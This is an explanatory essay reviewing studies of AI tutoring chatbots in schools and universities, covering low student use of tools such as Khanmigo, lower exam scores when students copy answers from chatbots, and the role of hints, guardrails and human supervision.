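The case for tutoring chatbots depends on students who have a chatbot using it to learn, an assumption that supporters seldom state. This is rarely a concern with a human tutor, who sees the mistake and starts talking. A chatbot usually responds only when a student writes to it, so a student who never does gets no help from it.

### Two years with Khanmigo

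In the longest test of this premise, *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The schools already gave students who were behind in maths an extra session of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of about four to eight. Within each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, at a level set by each student's latest test scores. Students could open Khanmigo, a chatbot, with one click. It gave hints and asked questions but would not supply answers. According to Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, this was the version that Khan Academy released in 2023, when Khanmigo ran on GPT-4. The other grades continued their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included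 practice software without a chatbot.

Students in the chosen grades practised for about half an hour a week, and over a school year they gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more in maths than the other grades. Most of the gain came in the second year, when they practised more. These averages include students who improved enough to leave the sessions. In the second year, students in the chosen grades were in the sessions for an average of 61% of the terms. Dividing that year's gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. This estimate is too high if students kept some benefit after leaving.

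Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, picked out 0.14 as the number to anchor on. That is reasonable for a school that can keep students in the sessions, and the licence costs only about $15 per student per year. But Khan Academy chose exercises using scores from the same test that measured the gain, which may overstate it. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add scores from the state exam, which was not used to choose exercises. The 0.14 is also the combined effect of practice and Khanmigo.

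No grade had Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so Oreopoulos and Low used an outside estimate for comparison. Taryn Eames and colleagues had estimated that an hour of ordinary Khan Academy practice produces a gain of 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee gain was 0.0072 SD an hour, which is within that range, so practice alone could account for all of it.

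The comparison is indirect. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains that the estimate behind it relies on changes in how much teachers use the platform. This method works only if nothing else raised students' scores in the years when their teachers used it more. Eames and colleagues also found that weaker students gained less per hour, and everyone in the Tennessee sessions was behind, so 0.0072 is rather good for them. Oreopoulos and Low credit the supervised sessions, but the scores alone don't rule out a small contribution from Khanmigo.

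The message logs make a large share unlikely. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year to their exercises. Nearly all of them (96%) tried the chatbot at some point, but the typical (median) student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in just 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most of the messages had little substance.

| What students sent Khanmigo | Share of messages | Example |
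|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% | A number with no explanation |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | A button asking it to check an answer |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | Asking what "perpendicular" means |
| A low-effort message | 12.6% | "idk", or a request for the answer |
| Something off the subject | 9.3% | Asking for a joke |

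The bare answers may have come from students who were barely paying attention, or from students who were answering as asked, since Khanmigo posed questions that a number could answer. Either way, only about one message in seven showed a student thinking aloud about maths. Students who mastered more skills also learned more, but the number of chats did not predict learning once Oreopoulos and Low controlled for skills mastered. This is only a correlation among students who all had Khanmigo, but it is consistent with the logs.

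### Why students don't ask

Learning researchers use the term "help avoidance" for students who are stuck and have help available but don't use it. Asking takes effort now, while the benefit comes weeks later on a test, if at all, and one mistake in one exercise doesn't seem worth the trouble. Students also have to understand a problem well enough to say what confuses them. Khan Academy's leaders concluded that many students could not do this, and Oreopoulos and Low cite their admission that the company's chatbot, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event" for most students.

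Some students made poor use of computer help before language models existed. In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger described students using a geometry program who seldom opened its hints when they needed them, and who often clicked straight through to the last hint because it gave the answer. A chatbot that refuses to give answers removes that shortcut, but it doesn't make students curious. Barshay reports that many Tennessee students first tried to get answers from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused.

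Low use of educational software is common enough to have a nickname, the "five-percent problem", after a 2024 article by Laurence Holt. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that about 5% of students use a program as its makers direct, while the rest don't log in or sit idle during the scheduled time. If that 5% gained 0.3 standard deviations (SD) and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by only 0.015 SD. Part of the 0.3 SD gain may also come from the students who follow the directions being more motivated.

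Hamilton County avoided much of this problem by scheduling practice during the school day. The median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year, whereas students in the chosen grades averaged nearly 11 hours in the second year. Students still in the sessions practised more as that year went on, but they chatted with Khanmigo no more than before. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote, so difficulty finding Khanmigo was evidently not why students had been ignoring it.

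### A reason to ask, or a person to encourage it

Students might ask for help more readily if they needed it to finish. Oreopoulos and colleagues built this idea into their one-lesson experiment in the same district, on a practice platform called NUMI. Some students could move on after attempting one question, while others had to watch at least a minute of the video and then answer three questions in a row correctly. Students who must solve several problems have more reason to seek an explanation and understand the method than students who can skip a problem.

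In the first exercise, the rule led students to attempt 4.6 more questions, of which they got only 1.2 right. It also raised the share who reached three in a row by 29 percentage points. On the test a week later, neither the rule alone nor the AI tutor alone produced a clear gain. Only students who had both showed a gain, and it was small. That fits the theory, but the gain comes from a single lesson and one test question, and it is the best of several comparisons, so it is more likely to be due to chance.

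Another approach is to put a person beside the student. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 355 primary-school children, who were supposed to use an AI reading platform for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone, and the others met in groups of two to five with a tutor. The tutors checked in with the children, kept them working and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. They were after-school programme staff in one district and middle-school students in the other.

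Among the children working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the platform. Average use was two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, while the platform's maker considers 30 necessary. Children who did use it tended to be better readers. Tutors raised use by one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, although they spent about half of each session talking instead of reading. Children with tutors also read 71% to 80% more stories. Their reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising because the extra reading totalled only 22 minutes over the whole programme in one district and 98 in the other.

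These trials provide little evidence about whether the platform can teach reading, because hardly anyone used it enough. They do show that a timetable can have little effect when nobody enforces it. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) reports better results from three quasi-experiments in low-income middle schools, where human tutors raised both students' use of maths software and their proficiency. The tutors worked online and spent the whole session on the software.

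### When the chatbot may push out other study

Some critics worry less that students will ignore a chatbot than that they will use it in place of other ways of learning. A student who can ask a chatbot may not read the notes, post in the class discussion or go to see the instructor, any of which might have taught them more.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, tested this at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to add a "virtual study assistant" to their course websites. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and based its replies on materials the instructor had selected.

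Students of those instructors ended the term with grades 0.29 SD lower across all courses, and 0.37 SD lower when Liu and colleagues compared only sections of the same course. They also viewed fewer course pages and were active on the site on fewer days. Recorded participation, which covers discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell most, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to college. Liu and colleagues suggest in their October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, that an AI tutor may displace students' existing activities.

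Students' requests are consistent with that suggestion. In nearly three quarters of them, students asked for information, explanations or solutions. About 11% concerned practice or test preparation, and in fewer than 1% students asked for feedback on their own work. In a survey, students who used the chatbot were more likely than classmates who didn't use it to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

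Only about 15% of students with access opened the chatbot even once, and about 40% of those had a single session, according to the full paper, as cited by Bartanen (2026) in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the whole loss of 0.29 SD had fallen on that 15%, each of them would have lost about 0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. One or two conversations with a chatbot cannot plausibly cause a loss that large. The same calculation for participation gives about 6 SD, which is not credible. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports losses among students who had access but never used the chatbot.

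If the loss is real, most of it must have had another cause. Students may take an official chatbot as a sign that AI is welcome in the course and start using ChatGPT, which would not appear in the trial's records. Liu and colleagues say that readers have to take the wider AI environment into account. Instructors may also have changed their teaching once they had a chatbot, for example by setting fewer online activities.

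Lower participation need not lower grades, either. Diligent students post more and score higher, so participation and grades would be correlated even if posting taught nothing. Some of the missing activity may be harmless, such as when a student asks the chatbot for a deadline instead of opening the course page. Skipping quizzes and assignments is more likely to lower grades, since they usually count towards the grade and provide practice. But if an instructor set fewer of them, recorded participation would fall without any student working less hard. The 0.90 SD difference in participation is therefore a reason to look at what changed in those courses, but it cannot by itself explain the lower grades.

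### How much 30 instructors can show

The Maryland trial is less precise than it looks from the number of students. Liu and colleagues assigned the chatbot to instructors, so anything particular to an instructor, such as how strictly they mark, affects a whole class. If instructors' average grades vary by 0.45 SD, the typical gap between two groups of 15 instructors due to luck alone (the standard error) would be 0.45 × √(2/15), or about 0.16 SD. A gap of 0.29 SD or more in either direction would then occur in about one in 13 such trials even if the chatbot did nothing. Adding students to each class would barely change this.

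The 0.45 is invented, but the result is consistent with the trial's own statistics, in which the 0.29 SD estimate is not significant at the usual threshold. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects such as chemistry and history, but not between lenient and strict graders, and it leaves fewer than 30 instructors to compare. Final grades are also a poor substitute for an unassisted test, since they can include homework that students did with the help of any chatbot.

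UMass Amherst describes a much smaller study of two back-to-back sections of an economics course with the same lectures and exams. In one section, 29 students were encouraged and guided to use tools such as ChatGPT, while the 28 students in the other could not use AI. Exam scores and final grades showed no measurable difference, and the students with AI were more engaged. With so few students, an effect of 0.3 SD in either direction could easily have gone undetected, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the Maryland loss. That loss also concerns a particular set-up, in which the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term.

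A chatbot can also steer students towards other help. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested a chatbot without generative AI in large undergraduate courses. It messaged students without waiting for a question, and it raised both final grades and the use of support such as tutoring.

### The same researcher in Arizona

Liu released a second study the same month and wanted people to consider the two together. It covered 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, who had access to Goblins, a maths site whose AI tutor can type, draw on a shared whiteboard and talk. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who solved fewer.

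This was not a randomised trial, so keener students may account for the difference. Half of the 6,000 students reached two problems a week, far more than the usual 5%. But only 6% spent half an hour a week on the site, a more common recommendation for such software. Two problems a week is a low threshold, so whether Goblins beat the five-percent problem depends on how much practice counts as enough.

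Liu suspects that Goblins' voice feature helped. Students could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages, and Goblins appeared to reach English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Teachers also chose which problems to assign to which students, and could upload their own problems. In Maryland, by contrast, most students had access to a chatbot on a course website but had no particular task to do with it.

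### What teachers can do

The best evidence is for making somebody responsible for students' use. A randomised trial by Oreopoulos and others, which Khan Academy lists in its own favour, covered about 5,500 students in 74 Indian schools. All the schools had Khan Academy, and some also had a lab supervisor who made sure that students used it for about an hour a week. Students in those schools scored 0.44 to 0.47 SD higher at the end of the year. This effect of getting students to practise is about three times the 0.14 SD that Oreopoulos and Low estimated for a full year of participation in Tennessee.

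Supervised practice did not get students in Tennessee talking to the chatbot, however, so a teacher who wants conversation has to ask for it specifically. The natural time is right after a mistake, when the teacher could have students tell the chatbot which step they think went wrong and then solve a new problem without it. The teacher could also read a few of the exchanges afterwards, which would quickly show whether the class was only typing "idk". These steps go somewhat beyond what the trials tested, but NUMI's results give them some support.

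Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo along similar lines. Barshay reports that it now says little to students who ask for help before trying a problem, and appears automatically when a student gets one wrong. Khan also plans to let a correct second attempt with Khanmigo's help count towards the five correct answers a student needs. This may well persuade more students to use Khanmigo. But a record of mastery that includes assisted answers measures how students perform with help as well as what they have learned, so it could mislead a teacher who relies on it to decide who is ready for the next topic.

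College instructors have less control over when students study, but they can still choose the settings and the tasks. After the trial, the University of Maryland advised its staff to treat the assistant as a structured supplement to course materials, problem-solving and office hours. In practice, this means checking whether it is set to give answers or to tutor, attaching it to a particular exercise, and keeping the quizzes and discussions students would do without it. Instructors can also watch whether activity on the course site falls after they introduce the assistant.

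Even if a class still ignores the chatbot, the rest of the software may be useful. Khan Academy now lets schools switch Khanmigo off, and a class in Tennessee that had done so would probably have kept most of its gain if it had continued practising.

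## Dependence: when help with the task prevents learning

Students in Tennessee lost interest in Khanmigo when it would not give them answers. General-purpose chatbots do give answers, and many teenagers use them. The worry is that students will finish a task this way without learning what the teacher set it to teach.

### What counts as dependence

A person is dependent on a tool when relying on it has made them less able to do the task without it. Heavy use alone isn't enough. Someone who can't read a road sign without glasses relies on them completely, but the glasses didn't weaken their eyes. To show that a chatbot makes students dependent, researchers have to show that its users do worse unaided than if they had never used it. In a trial, this appears as a negative learning gain.

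Offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, count writing notes and using a search engine as examples. Schools routinely teach offloading, as when students write down each step of a long calculation so that they don't have to hold it all in memory. Scaffolding is help that lets learners do what they could not yet do alone, and the teacher withdraws it as their skill grows. Bellwether, an American education non-profit, asks how much mental effort AI should relieve and how much it should deliberately preserve. Teachers already make that judgement whenever they decide how big a hint to give.

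Whether a calculator interferes with learning depends on the lesson. A sixteen-year-old who uses one in a physics problem still has to choose the equation and judge whether the result makes sense. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) calls this offloading and contrasts it with "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with hardly any checking. A nine-year-old who uses a calculator while learning multiplication tables is handing over the skill the lesson is meant to teach. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools. They found that calculators generally did not harm average students' pencil-and-paper skills when teachers used them alongside ordinary lessons, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold children back.

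A spell-checker that underlines a misspelt word leaves the writer to correct it, whereas autocorrect fixes the word before the writer notices. Some adults probably spell worse because of autocorrect. They are dependent by the definition above, but many of them wouldn't mind, because they hardly ever write without the software. Whether a student has become dependent is a factual question, but how much it matters depends on whether the student will need the skill without help or as a foundation for something harder. A student who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra even if a chatbot is always available to do the fractions.

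Giving students a full solution can help them learn, even though it seems to do their work for them. John Sweller and Graham Cooper found in 1985 that beginners in algebra who studied worked examples, which are problems printed with their full solutions, later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than beginners who had spent their time solving problems. A worked example serves as scaffolding because the student studies it and then tries a similar problem without it. Copying out the same solution for homework teaches very little. A chatbot may give the same solution to a student who studies it and to one who copies it, so nobody can tell from the reply alone whether it helped.

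### Why removing effort could reduce learning

Critics who expect chatbots to make students dependent reason roughly as follows:

1. Students build lasting memory and skill largely by working to recall things and solve problems themselves.
2. A chatbot can do that work for them in seconds, usually for free.
3. Students who can hand the work over usually will.

It follows that students with a chatbot will hand in better work and learn less from it.

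Decades of experiments support the claim about effort. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages. Some then reread their passage, while others wrote down whatever they could remember, which psychologists call retrieval practice. Five minutes later the students who had reread recalled slightly more, but after a week they remembered 42% of the ideas, compared with 56% for those who had practised retrieval. John Dunlosky and colleagues reviewed ten common study techniques in 2013 and rated self-testing as one of the two most useful.

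The desirable difficulties the Bjorks described include retrieval practice, spreading study over several days, and mixing different kinds of problem. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor tested mixing in 2007 by teaching college students to find the volumes of unusual solids. Students who practised one kind of solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, and students who practised them in mixed order got 60%. On a test a week later, the first group scored 20% and the second 63%. Mixed practice made students work out which formula to use, as the test did. A chatbot that names the right formula removes that step.

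Effort doesn't always lead to learning, however. The Bjorks called a difficulty desirable only when the learner can overcome it, and a student who stares at a blank page for half an hour learns little. A chatbot that helps this student start does them no harm. The argument about dependence is stronger when students could have done all or most of the work themselves but let the chatbot do it.

Students may also misjudge how much they have learned. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard found that physics students learned more from working through problems in class than from listening to a polished lecture, but felt that they had learned less. If students mistake effort for a lack of understanding, they can overestimate how much they learn from reading a fluent explanation.

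### A textbook, a chatbot and a tutor in Turkey

The best-known test of whether chatbots reduce learning took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem.

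The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to help the student solve the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was also given the teachers' solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results as fractions of full marks. The table converts them to marks out of 100, and calculates each chatbot group's mark by adding the chatbot's estimated effect to the textbook group's average.

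| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam was hard, so the 17% drop was 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. This is still a sizeable loss, roughly as large as the gain from a typical volunteer tutoring programme. The hints in GPT Tutor prevented this loss but did not improve learning. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, yet its students did about as well on the exam as students with a textbook.

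Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying from GPT Base. Most conversations with it included a request for the answer or simply repeated the question, whereas GPT Tutor's users increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. Students were also about as likely to be misled by GPT Base's arithmetic errors, which they should have been able to spot, as by its errors of logic. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the most common student message, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. But these errors don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. Where GPT Base tended to make errors of logic, students did worse on the practice problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam question.

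Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, and it is hard to predict how that would change the result. For problems that GPT-4 always answered correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks, with a margin of error that included zero. A more reliable chatbot might therefore do less damage. But copying from it would also be more rewarding, and in this school the practice scores counted towards students' grades. Students took the exam minutes after practising, so the trial can't show whether the loss would have grown or faded over time.

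Students didn't notice the loss. The GPT Base group did not think it had done worse or learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought it had done better when it hadn't. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's publication, that even high-achieving students were too optimistic and that teachers tended to dismiss AI's advantages. Microsoft, which sells the Copilot chatbot, also warns in its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that overdependence on chatbots can impair memory formation.

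### Thirty months of homework in a Chinese county

In the Turkish trial, the researchers provided the chatbot. Most students find one themselves and use it at home. *The 50 Percent Problem* points out that researchers struggle to see what happens there or connect it to the students' results. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses unusually good records from a county in central China. They include homework scores, homework times and monthly closed-book exam results for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, covering up to three school years. In June 2025, the students reported which month they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it, mostly Chinese products such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

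For each student who started using AI, Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in scores after the starting month with the change over the same period among students who never used it. If users' scores fell by 20 points while non-users' scores fell by 2, the estimated effect would be −18. This difference-in-differences method allows the two groups to start at different levels, but assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI.

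About six months after students started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Losses appeared more slowly on the provincial entrance exams, which outside examiners write and mark, because those exams cover several years of material. Students who had started at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college one.

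The losses were concentrated among students who seem to have had AI do their homework. Strömberg and colleagues classed users as outsourcing if they finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, faster than any non-user. After more than five months of use, 81% of users were in this group, which had very high homework marks and very low exam marks. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time, though their homework marks were higher, which suggests that they used AI too. Students who reported up to an hour of AI use a week lost about 5% on exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

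One reason to be careful with these numbers is that students had to remember when they started, in some cases nearly three years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in each app, but nobody could check that they did. If many students had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported month, but the scores did not. Dates that were too early would make a sudden loss look gradual without changing its eventual size. Still, teenagers' memories usually err in both directions, so it is a little surprising that scores did not fall early.

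A more serious problem is that students chose for themselves whether to use AI. Before they started, users and non-users had almost identical exam scores and similar family backgrounds. But a student who is losing interest in school may turn to a chatbot for that reason, and their marks would have fallen anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users ever had a drop of 20% over six months. Loss of interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, especially in the first two years, when most students who gave up on school would still have been non-users. It could still explain part of the effect and part of the link with hours of use.

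The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Monthly scores fell by 1.4 SD, enough to move an average student down to about the 8th percentile. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this extraordinarily large for education research and notes that the Nigerian after-school programme's gain was less than a quarter as big. The effect looks so large partly because averaging seven to nine subjects evens out students' high and low scores, so the SD of the average is only about half that of a single subject. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 SD, which would still move an average student down to the 20th percentile.

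Strömberg and colleagues say their result is similar in size to the Turkish one. In percentages it is, at 20% against 17%, but in SDs the Chinese loss in maths is about four times as large. Students saved only 5% to 6% of their weekly study time on homework, so Strömberg and colleagues suspect that they were also outsourcing weekday assignments and absorbing less in class. The gap between users' and non-users' homework times is also odd, because hardly any non-users finished in under 50 minutes, though some students must have rushed their homework or copied a friend's even before chatbots.

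The direction of the result is more certain than its size. It agrees with the Turkish experiment, and the loss also appears on exams that the students' own teachers did not mark. The estimated loss five months after starting shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, while the chatbots improved greatly, so students or teachers seem to have adapted somewhat. If the estimates are right, average scores across the county had fallen by nearly 10% by mid-2025. Comparing them with neighbouring counties' scores on the same provincial exams would be a useful check.

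### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in American data without asking anyone about AI. They used data from ALEKS, a McGraw Hill maths platform that did not add its own generative AI tutor. Students can paste an ALEKS word problem into ChatGPT within seconds, but to answer a graph problem they have to read a plot and move points on the screen. If chatbots were changing how students work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared.

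Over the eleven quarters that followed, the time students spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 26.9% in college and 31.3% in high school. It fell by 9% in middle school and hardly changed in fifth grade, which fits with younger children doing less schoolwork unsupervised. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

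Students can work faster without learning less, so Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at supervised placement tests taken after a period of practice. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, this drop would lower the share to about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as expected if students were using a chatbot during the test.

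The evidence for shorter study time is much stronger than the evidence for lost knowledge. The latter estimate rests on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues treat the opposite result on unsupervised tests as evidence against other explanations. That result shows that students use AI when they can, but not why supervised students did worse, because students can get help on an unsupervised test whatever the reason for their weak algebra. Students who reached college in 2024 had also missed ordinary lessons during the pandemic, which may have hurt their work on word problems more than their work on graphs. The researchers didn't observe any individual student use AI and then forget the material, and four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which has an interest in how schools respond to chatbots.

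### Giving up sooner

People used to instant answers might also stop trying when they no longer have them. Liu, Christian and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the Maryland trial, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, participants solved increasingly hard fractions problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and because the researchers had already given it each problem and solution, typing "answer?" was enough to get the right result. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

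In the second experiment, which fixed a flaw in how the first had excluded weak participants, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. In the third, which used reading-comprehension questions, the AI group solved 76% and the control group 89%. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up. The AI group skipped more often than the control group in all three experiments (20% against 11%, 10% against 7%, and 8% against 1%), although the difference in the second could easily be due to chance.

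Scores varied with how people had used GPT-5. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had not used the AI at all solved 89%. All of them had done about equally well on a short test at the start. But they chose how to use the AI, so the people who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the beginning.

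The participants were adults doing sums they had learned years before, and their pay did not depend on getting them right. Annoyance at losing the chatbot without warning could also explain some of the skipping, although in the later experiments the control group lost a sidebar too. The researchers tested people straight away and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Still, the experiments show that a strong model causes the same kind of loss as GPT-4 did in Turkey. The chatbot's answers in these experiments were correct, so mistakes can't explain the loss.

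### ChatGPT as tutor and ChatGPT as writer

Chatbots do not always reduce learning. The undergraduates who studied a new topic with ChatGPT were still about 0.2 SD ahead a week later. Contractor and Reyes explain this result by distinguishing tutoring from writing. A chatbot can tutor students, which makes reading and searching more productive because they can ask about whatever is unclear. It can also write the essay for them, which lets them hand in something good without understanding the topic. Access raises learning on average if the gains from tutoring outweigh the losses from delegated writing.

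Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read each student's ChatGPT conversations and sort the users by what they had asked for. The table compares each type of user with the control group, in standard deviations. The remaining 3% of users had only off-topic conversations.

| Main use of ChatGPT | Share of users | First essay, with ChatGPT | Test a week later | Essay a week later, without AI |
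|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 61% | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Writing | 9% | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage had vanished a week later. Those who asked it for explanations produced ordinary first essays and seem to have kept a modest benefit. However, only about six students had ChatGPT write for them, and none of the following week's figures is statistically reliable on its own. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised result for all students.

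That overall result also has weaknesses. The gain after a week is borderline and could be due to chance. Students with ChatGPT were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for roughly a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later. But students who had been given access to ChatGPT also wrote better unaided essays a week later, by 0.24 SD. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that ChatGPT led students to write longer essays in simpler language, and that some of the change lasted into the second essay. In the October version, the effects on length and readability are small and unreliable.

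The results in Turkey and at Middlebury, the American college, probably differ largely because of the task. Middlebury students had a fixed 35 minutes, so they could not use ChatGPT to finish early and leave. They earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, which gave them a reason to learn the material. In the Chinese county, students who finished their homework faster had more of the evening free. Contractor and Reyes say their results don't imply that widespread use of AI will increase learning, because students choose how long to spend on ordinary coursework and many will use AI to save time.

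The critics are therefore partly right. Students learn less when a chatbot does work they could have done themselves, and many let it do that work when the reward is a finished assignment. But students don't always do so. At Middlebury, most used ChatGPT mainly for explanations, in a setting where they benefited from understanding the topic and copying saved no time.

### "They use it anyway"

Teachers who adopt chatbots often respond to the worry about dependence by pointing out that students already use them. ei.study, an advice site for teachers, says of students using AI that "they already are, and they will continue to". In this view, a teacher who keeps chatbots out of a course loses the chance to influence how students use them and doesn't protect students from them.

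The facts behind this reply are mostly right. Far more American high-school students use AI for homework than have their school's permission, so banning it or having no policy doesn't stop them. A teacher deciding about homework should therefore compare a class that uses a chatbot with guidance to a class in which most students use one without guidance. A trial whose control group has no chatbot doesn't make that comparison.

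But students' existing use of chatbots doesn't show that adoption would improve matters, because some students don't use them and a teacher's approval may persuade them to start. Suppose that copying from a chatbot lowers a student's score by 0.2 SD and asking it for explanations raises it by 0.2 SD, roughly the sizes found in Turkey and at Middlebury. Suppose also that ten students in a class of 30 don't use a chatbot yet. If the teacher adopts one and all ten start copying, the class average falls by 10 × 0.2 / 30, or about 0.07 SD. Persuading a student who copies to ask for explanations instead raises that student's score by 0.4 SD, so five such changes would cancel the loss. Adoption is a good decision if the teacher's guidance changes enough existing habits, which is uncertain.

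There is some evidence that guiding students in how they use AI can help them learn. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that each gave all learners the same AI tool and randomly assigned some to be steered towards using it to learn, through written advice, note-taking, hints or set prompts. In four of them, the steered students did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise exam scores. Tutoring chatbots provided by schools have an extra difficulty, because students who just want the answer can easily use ChatGPT instead.

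Chatbot use can also make homework a misleading measure of learning. In the Chinese county, among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores tended to do worse on exams. A teacher who judged progress by homework would therefore think that some of the students learning least were doing best, and those students might not know they were learning so little. Whatever a teacher decides about chatbots, short closed-book tests in class would reveal the problem months before an entrance exam. They would also give students some of the retrieval practice that copied homework takes away.

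The argument that students will use chatbots anyway is weakest in the classroom, where they use one only if the teacher allows it. If a teacher sets aside a lesson for chatbot practice, the fair comparison is with what the class would otherwise have done in that time. In the Turkish school, the alternative was working through problems with a textbook and notes, and students who practiced with either chatbot did no better on the exam.

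## Answers, hints and guardrails

A common reply to the evidence on dependence is that the Turkish students had the wrong kind of chatbot. GPT Base lowered exam scores by giving students answers, while GPT Tutor gave hints and did not lower scores. On this view, teachers should choose a tutoring chatbot with guardrails that stop it from doing the student's work.

The case for guardrails and hints could rest on any of three claims. Guardrails might prevent the harm that an unrestricted chatbot does, they might help students learn more than they would with no chatbot, or hints might teach better than answers whatever the tool. The Turkish trial supports the first claim but gives little support to the other two. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus tutor, warns against reading the trial as evidence of a learning gain. A school could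 also avoid the harm by using textbooks instead of a chatbot.

### Help that is meant to end

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the idea of scaffolding in 1976, after watching a tutor help children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible and stepped in when the child got stuck, first with words and then by showing what to do. Wood later reduced this to a rule of giving more help after a failure and less after a success.

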